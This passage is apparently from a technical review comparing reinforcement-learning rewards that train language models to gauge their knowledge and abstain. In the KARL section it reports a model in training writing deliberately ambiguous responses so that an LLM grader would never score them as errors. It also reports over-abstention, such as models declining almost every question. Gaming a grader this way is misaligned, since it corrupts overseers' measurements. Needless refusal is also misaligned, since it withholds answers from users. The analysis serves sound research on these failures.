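The clearest gain is for Qwen on ESConv, where the new method has nearly the same macro F1 as plain GRPO but reduces the bias from 1.73 to 1.12. For Llama on ESConv, macro F1 improves by about 1.6 points and the bias falls from 1.27 to 1.03. On ExTES, the method improves macro F1 by 1.6 points for Qwen and 3.0 for Llama, but the bias hardly changes. The table has one figure per setting and no error ranges, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller differences mean.

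Zhou and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning and plain GRPO increase bias. On ESConv, this is true compared with an untrained model given two solved examples in its prompt. Qwen's bias was 1.19 with the examples and 2.22 without them, and the latter is higher than after either kind of training. On ExTES, the untrained models had a bias above 3.8 with or without examples. With two examples, untrained Llama had a lower bias on ESConv (0.81) than after training with the new method, but its macro F1 was only about half as high.

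#### How much of the bias comes from the test set

"Others" makes up 18.0% of ESConv but only 2.6% of the test set, because Kang and colleagues kept it rare. A model that ignored the conversation and picked strategies at random with their ESConv frequencies would pick "Others" seven times as often as it appears in the test set. Its bias would be about 1.28 on this test set, but 0 on one with the same frequencies as ESConv.

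That figure is close to the 1.30 that Zhou and colleagues report for Llama after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same two base models on ESConv and tested them on an ordinary tenth of the data. Macro F1 was similar (20.27 for Qwen and 19.97 for Llama), but the bias was only 0.31 and 0.26. They also used a lighter form of fine-tuning, so the test set may not account for the whole difference. Still, some of the improvement from 1.73 to 1.12 could come from the model choosing "Others" less often. Counting how often each model chose each strategy would settle this.

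A low bias is possible even on this test set. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate 7-billion-parameter model to choose the strategy and pass it to a larger model that wrote the reply. This planner had a bias of 0.36, about a third of the lowest Qwen bias in the table, and a macro F1 of 21.09. Zhou and colleagues discuss such planners but leave them out of their main comparison.

Other researchers have reduced bias without sorting prompts by what the model knows. Zhao and colleagues started from 100 ExTES conversations and had language models play both roles, try different strategies and score the results. They then trained on pairs of better and worse choices. In the Llama experiment mentioned above, this reduced the bias from 2.65 to 1.11 and raised macro F1 from 31.25 to 34.51. These figures are not comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, because Zhao and colleagues merged the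 16 strategies into eight. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to choose strategies and another to write replies. Training the strategy model on pairs of right and wrong strategies lowered its bias by 0.05 for Qwen (to 0.22) and by 0.08 for Llama (to 0.15).

#### Human ratings

Three annotators compared replies from the new method and from plain GRPO on 50 ESConv dialogues. On overall satisfaction, they preferred the new method 41% of the time and plain GRPO 25% of the time, and called the rest ties. The new method also led by 11 to 15 percentage points on acceptance, effectiveness and sensitivity.

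The annotators mostly agreed with one another, so their 150 ratings carry less information than ratings of 150 separate dialogues would. The satisfaction result amounts to roughly 21 wins and 12 losses over 50 dialogues. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about one time in six. The ratings favour the method, but the sample is too small to be convincing by itself.

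### Which parts of the method matter

Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. They ran these tests on ESConv only.

Both models did worse on accuracy and bias without the grouping than with the full method. For Qwen, this is hard to reconcile with the main results, where plain GRPO had a slightly higher macro F1 than the full method, unless the ungrouped version was something other than plain GRPO. If it was plain GRPO, it lacked the entropy term as well as the groups, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The most informative test would keep both the accuracy and entropy terms and apply the same entropy rule to every prompt.

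They then tested the two terms separately. The accuracy term alone improved every score for both models. The entropy term alone gave unstable results and made some scores worse. This is unsurprising because it rewards consistent wrong answers on known prompts as much as consistent right ones. Using both terms together gave the best results.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning with only the weakly known prompts and no special reward. They chose these prompts either by sampling ten answers or by asking the model how sure it was.

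| Supervised training data | Qwen macro F1 | Qwen bias | Llama macro F1 | Llama bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 22.10 | 1.79 | 21.79 | 1.30 |
| Weakly known, chosen by sampling | 20.91 | 1.22 | 18.07 | 1.11 |
| Weakly known, chosen by asking the model | 18.16 | 1.35 | 17.19 | 1.27 |

Choosing the prompts by sampling worked better than asking the model, which supports the sorting procedure. But the experiment also weakens the case for the reward, because selecting the training data achieved most of the full method's reduction in bias. For Qwen, it reduced the bias from 1.79 to 1.22, compared with 1.12 for the full method. For Llama, it achieved about 70% of the full method's reduction. It also lowered accuracy, especially for Llama.

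Zhou and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the training set was smaller. Training on a random sample of the same size would test that explanation and show whether the fall in bias came from the weakly known prompts or just from less training.

### No option to abstain

In all these experiments the model had to choose a strategy. Choosing "Others" doesn't mean "I don't know", because that option covers greetings and any kind of support not on the list. Zhou and colleagues did not measure hallucination. Choosing a poor strategy is different from making a false statement, so a model could stop overusing reassurance and still invent just as many facts.

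A developer also can't apply the formula to factual questions unchanged. These questions have no fixed list of possible answers, so log |S| would need a replacement, such as the logarithm of the number of sampled answers. The formula would also reward the wrong behavior on unknown prompts. Trying different strategies makes sense when there are eight of them and several may be acceptable, but a model that doesn't know someone's birthday is unlikely to find it in ten guesses. Ten different wrong dates would earn the full entropy bonus even though all of them are hallucinations. The disagreement among the dates might help a separate program detect that the model is guessing, but a user who asked once would still get a false date.

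Adding "I don't know" to the possible answers would not fix this. A model that abstained all ten times would have a solve rate and an entropy of 0, so its reward would be 0, the same as for repeating one wrong answer ten times. The reward would reduce hallucination only if it favoured abstaining over guessing on unknown prompts, however varied the guesses. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the method to other dialogue tasks, but *Yougen Zhou*, a bibliography of the first author's work up to 2025, lists only the original preprint from September of that year.

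## Other uses of measured uncertainty in training

Developers can use solve rates and entropy without turning them into a reward for the whole prompt. They can show the model these measurements along with the question, or score each answer by how many other answers agree with it. On reasoning problems, they can also use the solve rate to decide how much entropy to encourage.

### Giving the model an estimate of what it knows

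In UALIGN, Xue and colleagues put two numbers in the prompt after the question. One is the solve rate, and the other is semantic entropy, which is answer entropy computed after grouping answers that mean the same thing. They measure both on the training questions by drawing ten answers to each, and replace the reference answer with "Sorry, I don't know" if all ten are wrong. Training then has three stages:

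1. Two small add-ons to the base model learn to predict the solve rate and the semantic entropy from the question alone.
2. A reward model learns to judge whether an answer is correct. It sees the question, the answer and both numbers.
3. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains the main model, which also sees both numbers, to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The add-ons predict the numbers, so the finished system doesn't have to generate ten answers to each new question. The predictions are fairly good. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the predicted solve rate was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 80% of the time with Llama 3 and 82% with Mistral, compared with 50% for guessing.

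Solve rate and entropy carry different information. Suppose four of ten answers correctly name Punta Gorda as the capital of Toledo District, a solve rate of 0.4. If the other six are all "Belmopan", the model's most common answer is wrong and the entropy is 0.67. If the other six name six different towns, the most common answer is right and the entropy is 1.75. But entropy means little without the solve rate, because a model's answers can agree whether they are right or wrong.

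Xue and colleagues tested each number separately. They count a question as known if at least one of the ten original answers was right. Their precision score is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. Their truthfulness score is the share of all questions that it either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and declines. The table shows averages over the datasets TriviaQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and NQ-Open (Google searches). Two published averages don't match their columns, so the table gives recalculated values for those.

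| Numbers provided | Llama reward model accuracy | Llama precision | Llama truthfulness | Mistral reward model accuracy | Mistral precision | Mistral truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.25 | 68.70 | 41.72 | 75.69 | 68.11 | 39.45 |
| Entropy only | 75.93 | 67.45 | 41.01 | 75.49 | 65.52 | 38.83 |
| Solve rate only | 80.03 | 70.16 | 44.25 | 79.47 | 68.43 | 40.56 |
| Both | 81.71 | 70.72 | 43.71 | 81.00 | 69.83 | 41.79 |

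Most of the improvement comes from the solve rate. Entropy alone didn't help the reward model, and the final models did worse with entropy alone than with neither measure. Adding entropy to the solve rate improved both Mistral scores by more than a point. With Llama, it raised precision by about half a point and lowered truthfulness by about as much. It helped Llama more on LSQA, a dataset the model had not trained on, where precision rose from 76.14 to 79.56. These differences are small and have no error ranges.

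A rise in truthfulness could mean that the model has learned to decline questions it can't answer. The published figures suggest that this rarely happened. Truthfulness has two parts:

truthfulness = precision × share of questions that are known + share of questions that are unknown and declined

UALIGN mostly makes a model better at recalling facts it already knows. Two of the baselines answer every question, so dividing their truthfulness by their precision gives the share of known questions, which is 62.9% on SciQ and 40.0% on NQ-Open. On SciQ, UALIGN's precision of 76.44% accounts for 48.1 points of truthfulness. Its reported truthfulness is 48.0, so declining unknown questions added essentially nothing. On NQ-Open, declining added about 3.5 points, although 60% of the questions were unknown. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives a result slightly below zero, so the published figures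 aren't fully consistent.

### Describing knowledge in words

Dong and colleagues argue that a bare number such as 0.833 carries little meaning for a language model. In FAITH, they replace the number with one of four descriptions, based on six sampled answers. Each description has a value, and the reward is that value, plus 1 if the answer is correct.

| Description | Solve rate | Semantic entropy | Value | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
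|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has knowledge, honest | above 0 | 0 | +2 | 3 | 2 |
| Has knowledge, not honest | above 0 | above 0 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| No knowledge, honest | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No knowledge, not honest | 0 | above 0 | −2 | −1 | −2 |

"Honest" means only that all six answers agree. The first description matches highly known prompts, the second matches weakly known ones, and the last two divide the unknown prompts.

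The value is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it can't by itself make one answer score higher than another. A correct answer always earns one point more than a wrong one. "I don't know" earns the same reward as a wrong answer because neither matches the reference.

The next table compares FAITH with UALIGN on the same three datasets. Where the averages Dong and colleagues report don't match their columns, the table uses averages recalculated from the columns.

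| Training | Llama precision | Llama truthfulness | Mistral precision | Mistral truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UALIGN, supervised only | 70.22 | 43.27 | 65.61 | 41.30 |
| UALIGN, with PPO and a binary reward | 70.72 | 43.71 | 69.83 | 41.79 |
| FAITH, supervised only | 72.27 | 44.54 | 71.85 | 44.83 |
| FAITH, with PPO | 73.74 | 45.34 | 72.43 | 45.19 |
| FAITH, with PPO and retrieval | 74.31 | 46.09 | 72.22 | 45.34 |

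The supervised versions give the best comparison of words and numbers, because neither uses a reward. Precision is higher with words, by about 2 points on Llama and 6 on Mistral.

The evidence for the new reward is weaker. On Llama, PPO adds about 1.5 points of precision with FAITH's reward and 0.5 with the binary reward. It also adds 0.8 points of truthfulness, though Dong and colleagues incorrectly give 1.15 in their text. On Mistral, PPO adds only 0.6 points of precision with FAITH's reward and 4.2 with the binary reward.

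The figure of 4.2 is doubtful. Most of it comes from NQ-Open, where UALIGN's precision rises from 43.32 to 54.17 but its truthfulness falls from 21.55 to 19.64. UALIGN's PPO results are identical to those Xue and colleagues published, including a misprinted average, but the supervised results are new. The two rows therefore probably come from separate experiments that counted different questions as known.

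FAITH doesn't seem to teach abstention either. For Mistral on TriviaQA, truthfulness is 69.6% of precision in all three versions of FAITH. The simplest explanation is that 69.6% of the questions are known and the model almost never declines the rest, as one would expect when declining earns no reward.

The last row of the table adds a model that looks up passages in Wikipedia and revises the answer. Of the revisions that changed whether an answer was right, 87% on TriviaQA were corrections, but 60% on SciQ made a right answer wrong.

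Dong and colleagues also checked how much FAITH loses by predicting the description instead of measuring it. Measuring it on the test questions raised Llama's precision from 73.74 to 75.14 and made almost no difference to Mistral's. This is only a check on the predictor, because measuring a solve rate requires the correct answer.

### Scoring each answer by how many others agree with it

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) gives each answer its own score, whereas a solve rate or an entropy describes a whole set of answers. The model answers a question and then adds "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. During training with GRPO, it answers each question ten times. A second, smaller model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other.

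The model earns 1 point for saying "sure" when its answer is in a group of five or more, or "unsure" when the group is smaller. A correct answer earns 4 more points regardless of the model's stated confidence, and correct formatting earns up to 2.

Suppose six answers to the question about Toledo District say "Belmopan", three say "Punta Gorda" and one says "Dangriga". Leaving out the points for formatting, the rewards are:

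| Answer | Size of group | Reward with "sure" | Reward with "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmopan (wrong) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Punta Gorda (right) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dangriga (wrong) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unlike the values in FAITH, these rewards differ between answers to the same prompt, so GRPO can use them. At first they teach the model to be sure of the wrong answer and unsure of the right one. But the 4 points for correctness also make "Punta Gorda" more common, and once half the answers give it, the model earns more by being sure of it.

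The method depends on those 4 points. An and Xu added them because they feared the model would settle on one wrong answer and call it "sure". When they removed the points, the model instead abstained on almost every question. Without knowing anything, a model can earn the full confidence reward by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

They also removed training questions with a semantic entropy below 1, because the model would mostly learn to say "sure" on them. With natural logarithms, this excludes, for example, a question whose ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The method therefore uses uncertainty to select training questions, in addition to using agreement in the reward.

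An and Xu trained on 15,000 questions from ParaRel, a dataset of simple factual relations, and tested on ParaRel and three other datasets. Their main score combines a measure of how well the model keeps answering questions it got right before training with a measure of how well it abstains on questions it got wrong, and is low if either measure is low. R-Tuning is supervised training that replaces the answers to questions the model got wrong with "I don't know". "GRPO with entropy" uses semantic entropy to decide which questions the model should decline.

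| Model and method | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, R-Tuning | 79.0 | 49.5 | 43.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3, GRPO with entropy | 73.9 | 65.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3, agreement reward | 74.3 | 70.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, R-Tuning | 82.7 | 54.4 | 38.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, GRPO with entropy | 79.0 | 72.0 | 55.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, agreement reward | 76.6 | 81.1 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

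R-Tuning does best on the kind of question it trained on, but it abstains far too often on other kinds. On TriviaQA, it cut Llama's accuracy from 68.4% to 26.3%, while the agreement reward cut it to 61.7%. The agreement reward beats GRPO with entropy on all three unfamiliar datasets for both models, but the two methods used differently prepared training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

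An and Xu report that their model answers more questions but hallucinates more than a supervised method that uses semantic entropy. The supervised method avoided errors partly by declining questions it could have answered. An and Xu's model also takes three to four times as long as a plain prompt, because it writes out an answer even when it is about to abstain.

### Exploring more on hard reasoning problems

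In mathematics, a model that fails at first may succeed by trying another approach. Some developers therefore encourage entropy on hard problems and discourage it on easy ones, where extra reasoning mostly wastes time.

In *ARES*, the model attempts each problem eight times. *ARES* classifies the problem as easy if at least six attempts are correct, medium if three to five are, and hard if two or fewer are. It then counts the points in each attempt where the model was unusually uncertain about how to continue, such as a "however" or "therefore" that could lead in several directions. The target is the average count for problems of the same difficulty. Attempts lose reward for exceeding the target on easy problems, for falling short of it on hard problems, and for either on medium problems.

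The published formula can't be exactly what the program computes. It multiplies the penalty by a term that depends on the difference between the average count and the target. Since the target is defined as that same average, the penalty would always be zero. The main text applies the penalty only to wrong answers, but an appendix also describes an adjustment to correct answers on hard problems.

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pursues a similar idea but mainly aims for shorter answers. The method keeps a running solve rate for each question and labels the question hard if its rate is below the dataset average. The running rate rises quickly when the model improves and falls slowly when it does worse, so a few unlucky attempts don't change the label. In one version, the entropy bonus is five times as large on hard questions as on easy ones. A separate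 penalty shortens correct answers by comparing them with the shortest correct answer so far.

The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and AIME 2025 (a competition for high-school students). Length is in tokens. The starting point for *ARES* is the model after supervised training.

| Method and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Length before | Length after |
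|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ARES*, GSM8K | 92.3% | 95.7% | 332 | 279 |
| *ARES*, AIME 2025 | 55.0% | 61.7% | 17,895 | 22,619 |
| Luo and colleagues, GSM8K | 91.2% | 91.3% | 1,479 | 646 |
| Luo and colleagues, AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 36.3% | 10,958 | 7,311 |

The model in *ARES* learned to reason less on easy problems and more on hard ones. In a separate test on four visual math benchmarks, adding only the entropy reward to plain GRPO raised average accuracy from 53.4% to 55.2%. Luo and colleagues shortened answers at both levels with almost no loss of accuracy. They mainly compare their method with one that uses a different length penalty and no entropy bonus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of making the bonus depend on difficulty.

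Neither method teaches abstention. Both optimise accuracy and length on problems with checkable answers, and "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

### When entropy misleads

The advantage of entropy over a solve rate is that it doesn't require the correct answer. But entropy measures how much a model's answers agree, and a model can repeat the same wrong answer or vary its answers even when it knows the right one.

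If a model wrongly answers "Belmopan" in all ten attempts, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten gave the correct answer, and drawing more answers won't help tell the two cases apart. FAITH calls this state "honest" and gives it −1, a better score than the −2 for scattered guesses. A user might prefer the scattered guesses, since asking twice would reveal that the model was guessing. An and Xu's method has a related problem because it filters out low-entropy questions before training. These include questions where the model always gives the same wrong answer, so the model gets no direct practice at being unsure about them.

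A model may also express one true answer in many ways. Ten differently worded answers that all name Punta Gorda have an answer entropy of log 10, or 2.30, the same as ten different towns. Semantic entropy is meant to fix this by grouping equivalent answers, but it relies on another model to recognise them. "Punta Gorda, in southern Belize" implies "Punta Gorda", but the grouping model may reject the reverse implication and separate the two. If ten correct answers end up in groups of four, three and three, all of them fall below the threshold that An and Xu use, and their reward trains the model to be unsure of a fact it knows.

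Grouping can't help when a question has several right answers. A well-informed model asked to name any town in Belize could give ten different correct answers and have the highest possible entropy.

### How training changes entropy

Reinforcement learning also changes a model's entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next token. This differs from disagreement between final answers, although models with lower token entropy also gave less varied responses.

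Entropy usually fell sharply during training, and Jin and colleagues trace this mainly to tokens in answers with a positive advantage. When they held entropy near its original level, accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than without this control.

Entropy was also a poor predictor of performance. The table gives the rank correlation between entropy and the average score over 64 attempts. A value of 1 means the two always rise together, and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

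| Benchmark | Correlation with entropy |
|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.42 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.05 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.09 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 |

The sign of the correlation between entropy and scores depends on the task, and it can also depend on how the score is measured. On IF-Eval, the correlation changes from 0.63 to −0.32 when one success in 64 attempts counts as a pass. Some of the strong correlations may arise only because entropy and scores both change as training proceeds.

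The results on confidence matter more for abstention. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. After training, it gave higher probabilities to both, and the gap narrowed. Jin and colleagues call this miscalibration, although they measured how well the probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones, not whether confidence matches accuracy.

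They then changed the entropy directly. Adding a term that lowered it made the model more overconfident, and adding one that raised it reduced the overconfidence. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's before-and-after measurements of GPT-4, because only the entropy term differed between runs. Rewards that favour agreement on known prompts, as the formula of Zhou and colleagues does, also lower entropy, so they could make the model's confidence less useful for deciding when to abstain. It is still unclear whether the same happens with factual questions, since all of this training was on mathematics.

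## Rewarding "I don't know" only where the model cannot answer

A model won't learn to say "I don't know" if the reward treats that as a wrong answer. But if abstaining earned a bonus on every prompt, the model could collect it by declining easy questions too. Several methods therefore reward abstention only on prompts where all or most of the model's sampled answers are wrong. They follow R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches the same behaviour through training examples.

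### R-Tuning

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference. They then fine-tuned it on the reference answer, a question asking whether it was sure, and the reply "I am sure" if its original answer had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. For example, a model that had named Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District would learn to answer "Punta Gorda" and add that it was unsure.

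The model therefore still learns reference answers to questions it got wrong, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful over long training. Zhang and colleagues trained on the data only once, which limits the risk. They also tried replacing the reference answer with an expression of uncertainty. Later researchers often use "R-Tuning" to mean this variant, so results published under that name come from more than one procedure. Wei and colleagues, for example, sample 256 answers to each question and replace the reference answer with "I don't know" if all 256 are wrong.

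Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On questions with a false premise or an invented concept, models trained with R-Tuning declined 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But declining is always right on such questions, so an overcautious model would score just as well. Average precision is a better test, because it is high only when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On familiar kinds of ParaRel question, R-Tuning raised average precision by less than half a point. On unfamiliar kinds, it raised the largest model's score by 13 points and lowered the middle one's by 3.5.

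Another version sorts questions without reference answers, using the entropy of the model's answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", however much the model knows. Average precision was higher than with the original sorting in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

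When developers sort questions by correctness, the number of sampled answers determines how low the model's solve rate must be for a question to get an "I don't know" label. If one wrong answer is enough, a question is more likely than not to get the label when its solve rate is below 0.5. If ten answers must all be wrong, the solve rate has to be below about 0.07, and with 256 answers it has to be below 0.003.

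A model given supervised training on labeled questions may behave quite differently from its labels, because it has to generalize to new questions. An and Xu found that R-Tuning made models abstain far too often on unfamiliar datasets. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own answers and abstentions.

### Using fixed labels in a reward

Wei and colleagues tried using the labels from their 256 answers to set the reward. On unknown questions, abstaining earned +1 and every other response earned −1. On all other questions, they used the ternary reward.

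Under this rule, "every other response" includes correct answers, so the model loses a point if it later answers one of the unknown questions correctly. This should be rare at first, since the model has just failed 256 times, but it could become more common as training changes the model.

They also tried the same labels with a binary reward. On unknown questions, abstaining still earned +1, but on all other questions it earned −1, the same as a wrong answer. This reduced hallucination compared with the plain binary reward, but adding the labels to the ternary reward did not improve results overall.

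### KARL: abstain if every sampled answer is wrong

The rule in *KARL* is almost the same as this binary version, but the training program recomputes the label every time it samples a group of answers. By default, a group has eight. The rewards are:

| Response | At least one answer in the group is correct | No answer in the group is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | cannot occur |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
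| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention earns +1. If one of the six answers had been correct, each abstention would have earned −1.

The aim is to avoid abstention collapse, which occurred under the ternary reward in the *KARL* experiments. Training also has two stages, and the first mixes in a binary reward so that the model keeps attempting answers.

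The rule depends on recognising abstentions reliably. When a language model graded responses as correct, wrong or abstaining, the model in training learned to write ambiguous responses. The grader could count such a response as correct if it contained the right answer and as an abstention if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty for errors. KARL therefore searches for phrases such as "I don't know" first, and sends only the remaining responses to the grader.

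This prevents the trick but treats some partial answers as abstentions. One response to a question about hunting hawks predicted that the chicken population would probably increase, "but I don't know the exact outcome". It counted as an abstention, although a grader could have marked the prediction wrong.

### When answering pays under KARL

Let p be the probability that an attempt is correct, and suppose the other G − 1 responses in the group all attempt an answer. An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, as under the ternary reward.

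An abstention earns +1 only if the other responses are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^(G − 1). Its average reward is 2(1 − p)^(G − 1) − 1. Abstaining therefore pays more when:

(1 − p)^(G − 1) > p

The two sides are equal at p ≈ 0.20 for G = 8 and at p ≈ 0.13 for G = 16. Under the ternary reward, the threshold is 0.5.

If the model gets a question right one time in four, an attempt earns −0.5 on average. With G = 8, the other seven responses are all wrong only 13% of the time, so an abstention earns about −0.73 on average. The model therefore earns more by answering, even though it is usually wrong.

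A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has the same solve rate if it picks at random. At least one of its eight guesses will be right 90% of the time, so KARL will usually treat the question as answerable and reward guessing. *KARL* trains on open questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, but the rule would need to be changed for multiple-choice questions.

#### Group size also sets the threshold

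Developers normally choose the group size G by weighing more stable training against the compute needed to generate more answers. Under KARL, G also affects how willing the model should be to guess. The threshold is highest at G = 2, where it is 0.5, and falls to 0.32 at G = 4 and 0.13 at G = 16.

The *KARL* experiments compared group sizes (G) of 4, 8 and 16 using Llama 3.1. On questions from Google searches, abstention fell from 56.8% to 40.6% when G rose from 4 to 8, as expected from the lower threshold. It then rose slightly, to 42.2%, with G = 16. Perhaps few questions had solve rates between the thresholds for G = 8 and G = 16, or other effects of training outweighed the effect of lowering the threshold.

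#### When the other responses abstain

The threshold rises if some of the other responses are abstentions, because fewer attempts mean fewer chances of a correct answer. For G = 8, it rises to about 0.31 if each of the other responses has a 50% chance of being an abstention, and to 0.44 if that chance is 75%.

If all the other responses to a question abstain, one more abstention is certain to earn +1. An attempt can't earn more than that, so answering never has a higher average reward, even on a question the model would get right 90% of the time. KARL's rule therefore discourages abstention while the model is still answering but does little to get it answering again once it has stopped, which makes the first training stage important.

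### REIN: adding a judgment of the draft answer

In their method REIN, Huang and colleagues distinguish two causes of a model's errors. The model may lack the knowledge it needs, or it may have that knowledge but reason incorrectly. They argue that a model should abstain when it lacks the knowledge, but should try to repair its reasoning when that is at fault.

Each response therefore has three parts. The model reasons its way to a draft answer, judges whether the draft is reliable, and then gives a final answer or abstains. The total reward is:

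8 × accuracy + 4 × abstention + 2 × reflection + 3 × structure + 1.5 × presence

The last two terms reward the correct format and a non-empty reflection. The abstention and reflection terms work as follows:

| Term | +1 | −1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | correct final answer, or "I don't know" when none of the 16 final answers is correct | "I don't know" when at least one final answer is correct | wrong final answer |
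| Reflection | the judgment of the draft is right | the judgment of the draft is wrong | no clear judgment |

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a shop has 120 apples, sells a third of them in the morning and then sells a quarter of the remainder. The model's draft calculates the second sale as a quarter of the original 120, which leaves 50 apples. Its reflection finds the mistake and corrects the answer to 60. The reflection earns its point because it correctly judged the draft to be wrong. If the program had compared that judgment with the corrected final answer, it would have penalised the model for finding its own mistake.

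Huang and colleagues do not give numerical values for the accuracy term. If it is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the response earns full marks for format, the possible rewards after a wrong draft include:

| Judgment of the draft | Final response | Another response is correct | No response is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | corrected answer | 18.5 | cannot occur |
| wrong | wrong answer | 6.5 | 6.5 |
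| wrong | "I don't know" | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| reliable | wrong answer | 2.5 | 2.5 |

When another response in the group is correct, a model that has recognised its draft as wrong receives a reward of 6.5 for submitting it anyway and 2.5 for abstaining.

The answering threshold is correspondingly low. Leaving out the format and reflection terms, an attempt earns 12p on average. If the other 15 responses all attempt an answer, an abstention earns 8(1 − p)^15 − 4, so attempting earns more once p exceeds about 0.04. The threshold depends heavily on the missing detail about the accuracy term. If that term were −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, the threshold would be about 0.21.

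The reflection term has a different threshold, because the model earns more on average by calling a draft reliable only if the draft is more likely to be right than wrong. On a question it gets right one time in four, it should therefore say that the draft is unreliable and then answer anyway. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, the model solves x² − 4 = 0, notes in its reflection that it has listed only one of the two roots, and still gives 2 as its final answer. In their tests of Qwen 2.5, 455 of 747 wrong drafts led to wrong final answers. The reflection could warn a user about such errors, but only if the product displays it.

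### TIAR: a reward that varies with the solve rate

KARL and REIN treat a group with one correct answer the same as a group with seven. TIAR instead uses the share of non-abstaining attempts that are correct.

Pan and colleagues derive its abstention reward by comparing what abstaining saves with what it costs. With probability 1 − p, the answer would have been wrong, so abstaining avoids the loss of a point. With probability p, the answer would have been right, so abstaining gives up a point. The difference is:

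(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

The average reward for an attempt, 2p − 1, already includes the same gain and loss. TIAR counts them a second time, so the difference in average reward between attempting and abstaining doubles from 2p − 1 to 4p − 2, while the threshold stays at 0.5.

Suppose a group contains two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. A third of the six answers are correct, so each abstention earns +0.33 under TIAR, whereas it would earn −1 under KARL.

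Leaving out abstentions also keeps them from making a question look harder. If only one response attempts an answer, the estimate of p is very noisy, but it is right on average over many groups. If every response abstains, TIAR has no estimate and makes no adjustment. The finished method adds 1 − 2p to the abstention's advantage rather than to its reward, because Pan and colleagues found that changing the reward also weakened the signal for correct answers.

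The table shows how much more an attempt earns on average than an abstention, before GRPO turns rewards into advantages. The values for KARL apply when all the other responses attempt an answer.

| p | Ternary | TIAR | KARL, G = 8 | KARL, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.90 | −1.80 | −1.30 | −0.83 |
| 0.10 | −0.80 | −1.60 | −0.76 | −0.21 |
| 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.00 | +0.23 | +0.47 |
| 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.40 | +0.74 | +0.80 |
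| 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.40 | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| 0.90 | +0.80 | +1.60 | +1.80 | +1.80 |

A developer doesn't need to sort prompts to get a low threshold. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −1, and every abstention earns a, the threshold is (1 + a)/2. Setting a to −0.6 would give a threshold of 0.2, about the same as KARL's with G = 8.

Wei and colleagues tested this kind of change on CRAG with a search engine. When they increased *a* from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5, abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%, while hallucination fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%.

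KARL does differ from such a uniform reward on questions the model never gets right. On those questions, abstaining earns 2 points more than attempting under KARL, but only 0.4 more under the uniform reward with a = −0.6. KARL can therefore strongly favour abstaining on them and still favour answering when the solve rate is 0.25.

### Which threshold suits the user

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses L points, the threshold is L/(1 + L), which *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls Chow's threshold. Conversely, a threshold of t implies a penalty of t/(1 − t) points.

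| Rule | Threshold | Implied cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ternary or TIAR | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| KARL, G = 4 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| KARL, G = 8 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| KARL, G = 16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| REIN, if a wrong answer's accuracy term is 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With its default group size, KARL thus treats a wrong answer as about a quarter as bad as a correct answer is good. This suits someone trying to remember the title of a film, who will recognise the right one and lose only a few seconds on a wrong one. It also suits a researcher who wants leads and will check each one.

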